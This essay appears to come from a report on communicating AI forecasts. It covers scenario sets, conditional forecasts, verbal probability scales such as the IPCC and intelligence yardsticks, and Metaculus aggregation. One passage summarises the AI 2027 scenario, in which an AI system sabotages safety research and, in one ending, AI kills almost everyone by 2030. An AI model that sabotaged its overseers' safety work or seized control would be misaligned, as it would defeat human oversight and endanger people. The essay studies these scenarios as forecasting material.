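Although the approach is untested, a forecaster can make the condition awkward to remove by putting it first: "If nobody deliberately slows AI development, there is a 60% chance that the milestone will come by the start of 2030. If someone does, the chance is 20%." A third sentence can give the 30% chance of a slowdown and the overall 48% chance of reaching the milestone by then. If there is room for only one probability, it should be the 48%, because it is the only one of the three probabilities for the milestone that doesn't depend on whether there is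 a slowdown.

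## Writing sets of scenarios and stories with several endings

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, covering for example how capable AI has become, who controls it and what has happened to jobs. It may or may not come with a probability. Scenarios can differ from each other in many ways at once, whereas a conditional forecast changes one thing, such as whether governments slow AI development. Readers of four different scenarios should find it harder to reduce them to a single date, but this depends on how the forecaster built them.

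Forecasters use two main methods. Some choose a few major uncertainties and derive a set of futures from them, without treating any one future as the main one. Others write one detailed story that branches towards the end.

### Deriving a set from a few uncertainties

British officials built a set of five AI scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates that set, explains their method. The officials began with five important and very uncertain factors: how capable AI would be, who would have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it and how well countries would cooperate. For each factor they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations.

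The officials then checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that made no sense. If very weak AI could not coexist with very heavy use of it, for example, that would rule out 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three factors can combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each of the five from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every factor.

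| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation. The officials left out largely benign futures because departments were supposed to use the set to find weaknesses in their policies. The share of scenarios with a given feature is therefore not an estimate of its probability. For example, three of the five scenarios have a capability score of 4 or 5, but this does not mean that highly capable AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030.

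The June 2026 update has six factors, because the Office separated job losses from AI use. People can use AI widely without it replacing many workers, and one score can't show both. The update again has five scenarios. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", and continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The Office left the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its work.

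The pairs are the best feature of this set. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same low capability score. In the first, security measures contain most of the harm. In the second, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, and misuse is widespread. A minister who knew that progress would slow still wouldn't know which of the two to prepare for, and even a good distribution of dates wouldn't help them decide.

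All five scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so that departments can test policies against them. Anyone who quotes one of these scenarios as a forecast leaves out this assumption, which the 2025 edition called implausible for the period before 2030.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler design, with four scenarios that differ mainly in the pace of progress.

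| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with a lot of human help |
| Progress Slows | Clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days |
| Progress Continues | Many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Cognitive tasks in general, as well as people or better |

They score each scenario on nine abilities, from language to handling objects, and list evidence for and against it. They also add eight variants, such as "Forgetful AI", for futures in which some abilities lag behind or run ahead of the others. But the four main scenarios lie on a single scale, like the bands of a fan chart with names instead of percentages. These scenarios are easier to remember than the five British ones, but a minister can't learn from them who will control the technology or how many people will lose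 their jobs.

Scenarios go out of date just as distributions do, so somebody has to be responsible for revising the set. The OECD analysis uses information up to October 2025, and in its Progress Stalls scenario, AI stays at roughly the level it had reached then. AI has improved considerably since, so progress could still stall, but only at a higher level.

### Branching one story late

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a story with two endings. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. The company automates its own programming in early 2027, and by October its staff have signs that its best system is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to carry on. In one ending they keep racing against China, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the other they slow down, and humans stay in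 control.

The two endings give readers a range of outcomes for humanity, but not a range of dates. They share everything before the branch, including AI taking over AI research in 2027, and adding more endings would not change that date.

The probabilities of all the endings add up only to the probability of the trunk, the part of the story they share. In the invented milestone forecast, 2028 is the most likely year, but the chance of reaching the milestone that year is only 13%. A story that reached the milestone in 2028 and then split into ten endings would divide that 13% among them and leave out the other 87%.

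The team described its uncertainty about timing in notes outside the story. In a text box, it explains that AI's rise from research assistant to better than any human, which takes about a year in the story, could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In November 2025 the team added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. A reader who skips the boxes, or who read the introduction before November, sees only the year in the title.

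The dates in a long story are also hard to change. Lifland told AXRP that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. Shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so they made few changes. Forecasters who publish a distribution can update it whenever they change their minds.

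Lifland also said that the team thought the race ending was more likely, but added a second because they wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. While writing the second ending, they tried a version in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but could not make the politics believable. They probably would not have discovered this problem by making a table of dates.

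Writers can vary the timing by writing several storylines, each with its own endings. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five core scenarios, which differ in whether AI speeds up AI research or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings, so readers have to keep track of ten, and most will probably remember one or two.

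The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040* in July 2026. The new story is a recommendation instead of a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the authors give this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

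The years in the two titles therefore mean different things. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year, whereas 2040 is a year it wants governments to aim for, though it thinks they probably won't. Someone who knew only the titles could conclude that the team had moved its forecast 13 years later. In fact, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown.

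*AI 2040* also shows that even a very detailed story can leave out an important branch. One admiring commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the story, although it would have strong political reasons to. A method that starts from a list of uncertainties makes such gaps somewhat easier to spot, because anyone can check whether "who owns the companies" is on the list.

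### Why detail lowers the probability

Suppose a story has three main events. A company automates its programming by a certain year, which has a 50% chance. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that a foreign government steals the system. If both happen, there is a 40% chance that the company's own government takes control of it. The chance of the whole story is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12

None of the three events is far-fetched, but there is an 88% chance that at least one of them won't happen as described. Adding a fourth event with an 80% chance would bring the probability of the whole story below 10%.

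Readers often find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, because each detail gives a reason for the next. The mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with people attending a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second can't be more likely, because every future that fits it also fits the first. But the average estimates were 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

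Lifland described this trade-off on the AXRP podcast. His team had to give the AI in its story particular goals, and chose ones it thought had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. But he pointed out that a story can also be too normal. If there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event, a writer who always picks the most likely option will leave it out every month. Over three years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67%. A realistic story therefore needs a few surprises, even though each one will probably be wrong.

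It is unfair to dismiss a scenario just because its details are improbable, since whatever happens will also be full of improbable details. It is more useful to ask how likely something broadly similar is, and *AI 2040* gives a probability for its plan in this sense. Detail also makes a story easier to check. A scenario in which AI "transforms the economy in the coming years" is too vague to measure progress against. The *AI 2027* team, by contrast, later compared its detailed story with events and judged that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the story's speed.

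Experiments on business planning suggest that scenarios can help or harm judgment. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another, overconfidence. A detailed story seems more likely than it is, so people take seriously a future they would otherwise have ignored. People in his experiments gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning made people's choices depend less on how a problem was worded and improved their decisions.

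Reading scenarios in a report is different from working through them in a planning exercise. In *Scenarios as Channels of Forecast Advice* (2013), Önkal, Sayım and Gönül studied something closer to reading. They showed participants past data and a model's forecast, with a best-case story, a worst-case story, both or neither. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) later found that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could worsen people's demand forecasts and their decisions about how much to produce. Adding such stories to a good distribution may therefore do harm.

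### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank of England has used scenarios with a much larger audience. It adopted them in 2025, following the Bernanke review, according to Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. At first they accompanied a central forecast, as in the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* of February 2026. In April, after the conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices extremely uncertain, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast.

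The Bank of England calculated that inflation would peak at a little over 3.5% in Scenarios A and B, and at over 6% in Scenario C. The scenarios differed partly in the path of energy prices and partly in second-round effects, which are further rises in wages and prices as people respond to the initial ones.

The Bank drew the three paths on one chart, but they were far from equally likely. Two months later, in the speech *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, said that A and B were fairly central, while Bank staff had placed C at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices, judging by financial markets (Taylor, 2026). Someone who gave the three scenarios equal weight would expect inflation to peak at about 4.3%. Giving C a weight of 5%, which is crude but closer to the staff's view, lowers this to about 3.6%.

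The scenarios were also hard to compare because the Bank changed two things at once. Taylor laid out the possible combinations in a grid and added two of the missing ones, which he called T and M.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Moderate effects | Strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| As markets expected | A | T | |
| High for longer | | B | M |
| Severe rise | | | C |

Inflation is higher in C than in B, but those two paths don't show how much of the difference comes from energy and how much from wages. Taylor filled in all nine cells and found that energy prices accounted for most of the differences in the first year, while second-round effects mattered more in the second and third. AI scenarios have the same problem on a larger scale. Two of the British scenarios may differ in six ways, so a department whose policy works in one and fails in the other won't know why. It helps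 to include at least one pair of scenarios that differ in only one respect.

Taylor also passed on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people tend to take the middle scenario as central when there is an odd number of them. Another member, Swati Dhingra, may have done this in May when she said that interest rates looked high enough if Scenario B came about (investingLive, 2026). But she did state the condition, and one expert's remark can't show how the public read the chart.

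Data published with the Bank of England's July report again included a central projection alongside the scenarios. When the Bank raised interest rates in November, the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, put one figure from the Bank's new outlook in a headline, *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*. That figure falls in the wide gap between the peaks of Scenarios B and C. This doesn't show that the April scenarios were wrong, because the Bank had six more months of information by November. But a fan chart would have shaded part of that gap, whereas readers who see three separate lines may assume that one of them has to be right.

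Former members of the committee told Central Banking that scenarios were still the best approach in such uncertain times. Taylor sees them as an addition to a central forecast rather than a replacement. He argues that markets and commentators will supply a central view if the central bank doesn't give its own. Nobody seems to have measured what the public took from the April scenarios, and McMahon and colleagues did not include scenarios among the formats they tested.

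### Whether to attach probabilities

The Government Office for Science argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty of the kind that surrounds AI. Its scenarios are for testing whether a policy would survive in several futures, and policymakers can do that without knowing how likely each future is. Adding probabilities might weaken the test, because a department that saw "10%" beside the Take-Off scenario could decide not to test its policies against it.

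A probability can also turn one scenario into the headline. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave moderate AI progress a 47% chance, more than they gave either slow or rapid progress. A newspaper could fairly report that economists think moderate progress is most likely. Many readers would then forget that the same economists thought progress was slightly more likely not to be moderate.

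However, readers will give some scenarios more weight than others even if the forecaster doesn't. Some will choose the one that suits their plans, and others will take the middle one. In the British update, the third of the five scenarios is Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and people keep control of most tasks. A reader who takes the middle scenario as the forecast will therefore plan for one of the more pleasant futures in the set.

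Leaving out probabilities can also hide what the experts think. When Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although all the experts thought a wide range was plausible. This appears in a late chapter, while the executive summary says only that the evidence is insufficient to rule out any of the four scenarios. A minister who reads only the summary therefore has no reason to give the middle two more weight.

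Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult, because the probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility. The British scenarios overlap, and the Office expects the real future to combine elements of several. The OECD scenarios don't cover every possibility. It is therefore hard to say what the probability of a scenario such as Open Frontier would refer to.

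Broad groups avoid this problem. The Office already sorts its five scenarios into three groups, according to whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. With a clear rule for telling the groups apart, forecasters could give each group a probability and keep the stories as illustrations. They can reasonably leave out the probabilities if the scenarios are for use inside government, since officials can explain at a workshop that the scenarios are not equally likely. But a set published for journalists should include the probabilities, because journalists won't have that explanation.

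For a forecast about timing, the simplest groups are periods of years. The invented forecast gives the milestone a 30% chance of coming before 2030, a 53% chance of coming in the 2030s and a 17% chance of coming in 2040 or later. A forecaster could write a short story for each period, so that the stories differ in date from the start instead of sharing a beginning. The middle story would probably become the headline, since it has more than half of the probability. If the forecaster instead divides the years at 2030 and 2035, the three chances are 30%, 38% and 32%, and no story stands out as the forecast.

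## Using words with fixed probability ranges

Writers often describe AI forecasts with a word such as "likely" or "unlikely" instead of a percentage. Such words fit easily into a briefing or a headline, but people disagree about what they mean. A calibrated verbal scale ties each word to a published range of probabilities. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have used such scales for years, and researchers have tested them on thousands of readers.

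### The IPCC's two scales

The best-known scale comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives seven terms with their probability ranges. The last column of the table applies them to the invented milestone forecast.

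| Word | Probability | Correct for "the milestone will come by" |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | March 2078 or later |
| Very likely | 90–100% | January 2045 or later |
| Likely | 66–100% | July 2034 or later |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | March 2030 to July 2034 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | March 2030 or earlier |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | May 2028 or earlier |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | June 2027 or earlier |

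The milestone is therefore "unlikely" by the end of 2028 (an 18% chance), "about as likely as not" by the end of 2031 (50%), and "likely" by the end of 2035 (72%). The ranges overlap on purpose, so an outcome with a 95% chance is "likely" as well as "very likely". IPCC authors may also use a few other terms, including "more likely than not" for anything above 50%.

A scale like this loses a lot of detail. The chance of reaching the milestone rises from 18% at the end of 2028 to 30% a year later, but the word for both is "unlikely". If a forecaster raised the estimate for some date from 35% to 65%, the word would stay the same, but a rise from 65% to 67% would change it.

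The IPCC's second scale, for confidence, describes how well supported a finding is. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for combining them, though more evidence and more agreement should lead to more confidence. Confidence is separate from probability, so a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair die has only a one-in-six chance of showing a six.

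AI forecasters who borrow the IPCC's likelihood scale usually leave out its confidence scale, which is a mistake. Under the IPCC's rules, authors can give a likelihood without stating their confidence only if that confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they are supposed to report that instead of a likelihood. Few forecasts of advanced AI would meet the standard for using "likely" on its own. A forecaster can still give a probability such as 72%, but should add that the evidence is limited and that other forecasters disagree.

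In their guidance for the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase fits the 50% forecast for the end of 2031 because that figure comes from a distribution that also assigns probabilities to every other date. A forecaster with no idea when the milestone will come should say so instead. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a numerical range to any of the seven words.

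The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales are hard to distinguish in practice. According to Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, critics found that the IPCC's fifth report applied them inconsistently and that the differences between them remained unclear.

### Intelligence yardsticks

American intelligence analysts follow a standard called ICD 203, in which "roughly even" means a 45–55% chance, "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%, with matching terms for low probabilities. British analysts use a "probability yardstick" with seven terms: "remote chance" (up to about 5%), "highly unlikely" (10–20%), "unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic possibility" (40% to just under 50%), "likely" (55–75%), "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (95% or more). *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's simpler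 scale, which has five terms.

The same forecast sounds different on each scale.

| Milestone by the end of | Chance | IPCC | US | UK | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 18% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2031 | 50% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance | No word | Even chance |
| 2035 | 72% | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 2039 | 83% | Likely | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely |
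| 2049 | 94% | Very likely | Very likely | No word | Highly likely |

The British yardstick has gaps between its ranges, which spare analysts from arguing over whether something has a 79% or an 81% chance. But a forecaster who reads probabilities off a curve will sometimes get one that falls in a gap. In the invented forecast, this happens at the median, the figure most people will ask about.

The scales also differ on where "likely" begins. It starts at 55% on the UK and US scales, 60% on NATO's and 66% on the IPCC's. A forecaster asked for the first date by which the milestone is likely would answer September 2032, June 2033 or July 2034, depending on the scale. Readers could easily mistake these different dates for a disagreement about AI.

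The choice of scale changes what "likely" means in the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast. If we again use an invented 30% chance of a slowdown, the overall chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 39% to 56% on the American scale and 46% to 70% on the IPCC's. Both ranges include 50%, so readers can't tell from the word whether the milestone is more likely than not to arrive in 2027.

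### What readers think the words mean

Publishing a scale does not ensure that people read its words as defined. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the probability the IPCC authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the words, and another could click a button to see the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two groups saw a range printed beside each word, either the official range or a narrower one.

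| Word | Official range | Median reading, no range printed | Median reading, range printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, people interpreted the stronger words as closer to 50% than intended, and the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing a range reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%, which is still poor given that participants could see the range on the screen.

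The experiment probably exaggerates the trouble with "unlikely". To get enough sentences with negative words, the researchers rewrote some, so participants had to work out what it means for heat waves to be "very unlikely" *not* to become more frequent. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* and found that negative wording harmed people's judgments. AI forecasters can often avoid it by writing that a milestone will likely take longer than the end of 2028 (an 82% chance), instead of that it is unlikely to come by then.

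The same team then surveyed a national sample of Americans and found, in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012), that people's readings of the words were related to their ideology and their views on climate change. This matters for AI, where readers also have strong opinions. Printing the range helped regardless of those views, but it helped only a little. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 21% of best estimates fell within the official ranges with words alone, 19% with access to the table and 30% with the range printed beside the word. On average, people in that survey put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, so the two words barely distinguish one event from another.

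*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the ranges raised agreement with the guidelines from 27% to 40% and made the words' meanings more similar across languages, which is an advantage for an international report on AI. Participants who had only a link to the table of ranges opened it about one time in eight.

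Budescu proposed changing the scale as well as printing the ranges. His team based new cut-off points on how Americans used the words in daily life, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Some of this gain is automatic, because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider, so more answers fall inside them. But he is right that people will find a scale easier to follow if it matches how they already speak. He also wanted ranges that didn't overlap and that authors could narrow when the evidence allowed, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)".

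### Where to put the numbers

Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale, whose ranges don't overlap. They gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports. Participants saw the probability words alone, with a link to the table, with a pop-up that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, or with the range in brackets after the word. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official range, and whether the person's best estimate fell inside the official range.

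| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of the people given a link or a pop-up reported using it or were recorded using it, even though the instructions mentioned the pop-up. Those who opened the table did so for an average of two of the eight statements. Very few readers will therefore see a definition of "likely" that a forecaster puts in an appendix.

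People also did better here than in the IPCC studies, even with words alone. On average they read "likely" as 73%, compared with 54% in the 2012 survey, and they placed "likely" and "unlikely" further from 50% than the American scale does. Whether readers interpret a word as closer to 50% than the scale does depends on the word, the subject and how the scale defines the word, so we can't assume that readers of AI forecasts will behave like either group.

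Mandel and Irwin also tested the numbers without the words, which the other studies had not done. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, first saw the NATO table and then read about a group of 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive (or die). Some participants saw the word, some saw its numerical range, and some saw both.

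When people saw only the word, on average 40% of the range they gave fell within NATO's range for that word. This rose to 72% with both the word and the numbers, and to 75% with the numbers alone. The last two results are too close to separate, so adding the word to the numbers had no detectable effect.

The experiment also suggests why average readings can be so close to 50%. Among people who saw only a word, 37% gave a best estimate between 49% and 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both and 6% of those who saw only numbers. About one in nine of the word-only group answered 50% and gave no range around it. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people don't translate such words into numbers. The scenario may also have made people think of 50%, since every version mentioned *half* of the civilians. But that phrase had little effect on people who saw a printed range, so the word "likely"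 alone must not have given the others a clear number.

In all these studies, the participants who did best could see the range while they answered, so the experiments mostly measured whether people accept a definition printed next to a word. They did not test what readers remembered later, what they would tell someone else or what they would decide. The results show that putting the range in brackets helps readers understand a sentence while they are reading it, but not that they will remember the range afterwards.

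### Likelihood words in official AI assessments

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. In that edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and that energy shortages will likely not prevent developers from using more computing power this decade. Neither the summary nor the introduction gives "likely" a probability range, and the glossary defines "probabilistic" and "risk" but not "likely".

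They rely even more heavily on "plausible", which they apply to all four of the OECD's scenarios for 2030. This is reasonable as a warning against planning for only one case. But people might call both a 5% chance and a 60% chance plausible, so the word does not help a minister decide how much to spend on each scenario.

Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues report numerical forecasts from a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, while superforecasters gave 8%. On the IPCC's scale, these would be "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A reader given only these words would know that the two groups differed, but not that the experts thought the acceleration two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did.

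The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines its probability terms in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It puts the British yardstick near the top of the report and explains that it uses the yardstick for every judgment. For example, it says that AI will "almost certainly" keep making parts of cyber attacks more effective, and that there is a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027.

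The definitions can change how a reader should respond. The NCSC called it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated advanced cyber attacks by 2027, which on the yardstick means a chance of 25–35%. Many people would feel free to ignore a possibility described as "unlikely", but a bank that heard "about three in ten" would probably make some preparations. The next sentence of the assessment leaves out this possibility, stating without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

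Defined words also let outsiders check a forecaster's record, as they can with the coverage of an interval. Over many judgments, between 55% and 75% of the events that the NCSC calls likely should happen. But a precise probability is of little use if nobody can tell whether the event occurred. In the same assessment, the NCSC says that keeping up with the most advanced AI will almost certainly be "critical to cyber resilience", and no later observation could clearly show this to be wrong. Budescu and colleagues made the same point about climate forecasts, where people can disagree about what counts as a "large abrupt" change in ocean circulation as well as about what "very unlikely" means.

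Even trained analysts can use these terms inconsistently. The NCSC says in one place that a divide will "almost certainly" appear between protected and vulnerable systems, and links this to the growing importance of large-scale cyber security. Elsewhere, it says AI is "likely" to make such security more important. On the yardstick, the two terms are at least 20 percentage points apart.

### How the words travel

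Reports of a forecast often keep its probability word. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* kept "almost certainly" and "highly likely" from the NCSC's 2025 assessment. In a 2026 speech hosted by RUSI, a defence institute, the agency said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across the country's critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly and RUSI's own *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* both repeated the date and the "likely". These are only three cases, but they preserved the forecasts better than the news stories about AI timelines that dropped a range or a condition.

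RUSI's sentence uses the word "likely" without its probability range. It also says that advances in AI "are likely to accelerate the threat", where the word may be ordinary English rather than a calibrated judgment, and a reader cannot tell the two uses apart. Someone who sees "likely by 2028" in a news story will decide for themselves what it means, and in the experiments people's interpretations differed widely.

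The forecaster's own press office can also replace a word that has a fixed range with one that doesn't. An earlier NCSC assessment, published in January 2024, said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, but the headline of the NCSC press release said that the threat was "expected to rise". "Expected" is not on the yardstick. It could mean that something is nearly certain, that it is more likely than not, or that it is the average of several possibilities. When the forecast is a date, the last two meanings can be years apart. The same ambiguity arises when an AI company writes "we expect" a certain kind of system by a given year.

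Word choice can also push readers toward a decision. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was described as "quite uncertain", although other people gave the two phrases the same numerical meaning. "A realistic possibility of human-level AI by 2031" and "human-level AI is slightly more likely not to come by 2031" can describe the same forecast, but the first will probably alarm more people. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't. They also warn that readers may interpret a word differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, which could be a particular problem for forecasts of AI disasters.

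### Dates need more than one word

Calibrated words replace the probability in a forecast but not the date, so "likely by the end of 2035" still contains a single year. A reader who remembers it as "2035" has reduced the forecast to one number, and that number isn't the median. A forecaster can also make the same distribution sound early or late by choosing which word to publish. For example, "more likely than not by early 2032" sounds much sooner than "likely by the end of 2035".

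The IPCC's scale can describe single events, so a forecaster can use it for an AI milestone. But the correct term can change just because time passes. In the invented forecast, the milestone has a 68% chance of arriving by the end of 2034, which is "likely" on the scale. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2029, the chance falls to 61%, and the correct term becomes "about as likely as not".

The words work better with a range of dates, just as climate scientists often use them with ranges for quantities such as temperature. "The milestone will likely come between mid-2028 and the start of 2045" has no single year for a headline writer to quote. But "likely" covers anything from 66% upward, so the reader can't tell that this is an 80% interval. Replacing the word with "there is an 80% chance that" fixes this, though it makes the sentence slightly longer. A forecast can also give two dates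 with different words, as long as it includes the numbers: "The milestone is unlikely (18%) to come by the end of 2028 and likely (72%) to come by the end of 2035."

Forecasters often resist adding numbers to their words because an exact percentage seems to claim more than they know. A range such as "likely (65–75%)" partly answers that objection, and the experiments on trust give little reason to think that numerical ranges make forecasters much less credible. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that had its analysts add numbers to their words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". At first the analysts objected that the numbers would make their judgments look like scientific measurements. They got used to the numbers over time, and the head of the trial reported that people paid closer attention to the judgments.

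## Showing the spread of many forecasters' answers

Forecasting sites and expert surveys often collect hundreds of forecasts on the same question. Most publish a community forecast, which combines the answers into one. Some add a histogram, a bar chart showing how many forecasters gave each answer. Readers can see from the histogram whether forecasters agree, but the median printed beside it is much easier to quote.

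### From many answers to one

A histogram for a yes-or-no question divides the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and shows how many forecasters' answers fall in each. An older version of the Metaculus page for *Will 10-day out weather forecasting reach 60% accuracy before 2029?* had a histogram of 69 forecasters' answers. The page gave the community forecast as 80%, and listed a median of 80.0% and a mean of 74.7% beside the histogram. The mean was lower than the median because some people gave much lower answers.

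For a date question, a survey can ask each person for one date and count how many people gave each date. Metaculus instead has each forecaster use sliders to draw a whole probability distribution, combining up to five curves if they want several peaks. The site merges everyone's distributions into one and takes the median and quartiles from it. Half of the probability lies between the quartiles, which are the 25% and 75% points. The chart can look like a histogram, but its height shows probability instead of a number of people.

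Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and weights number *n* in proportion to e^√*n*. If 1,900 people have forecast, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight. A histogram that counts everyone equally can therefore have a different median from the one the site shows.

The weighting matters most on questions that stay open for a long time. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. Its main question about general AI opened in 2020 and closes in 2199, so a forecast on it can stand for almost 18 years without renewal.

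More elaborate weighting seems to add little. Metaculus used to publish a second pooled forecast that gave more weight to people with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best* found that pooling only the best Metaculus forecasters usually did worse than pooling the whole crowd.

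Metaculus also hides the community forecast when a question first opens, so that the earliest answers don't anchor later ones. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help readers who arrive later.

In autumn 2026, Metaculus listed the arrival of the first general AI system as "08 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 - Oct 2036)", with 1,900 forecasters. Putting the range on the same line as the median is good practice, but the list doesn't label the two outer dates as quartiles. A reader who takes them for the earliest and latest possible dates will miss that the community gives a 50% chance of a date outside the range.

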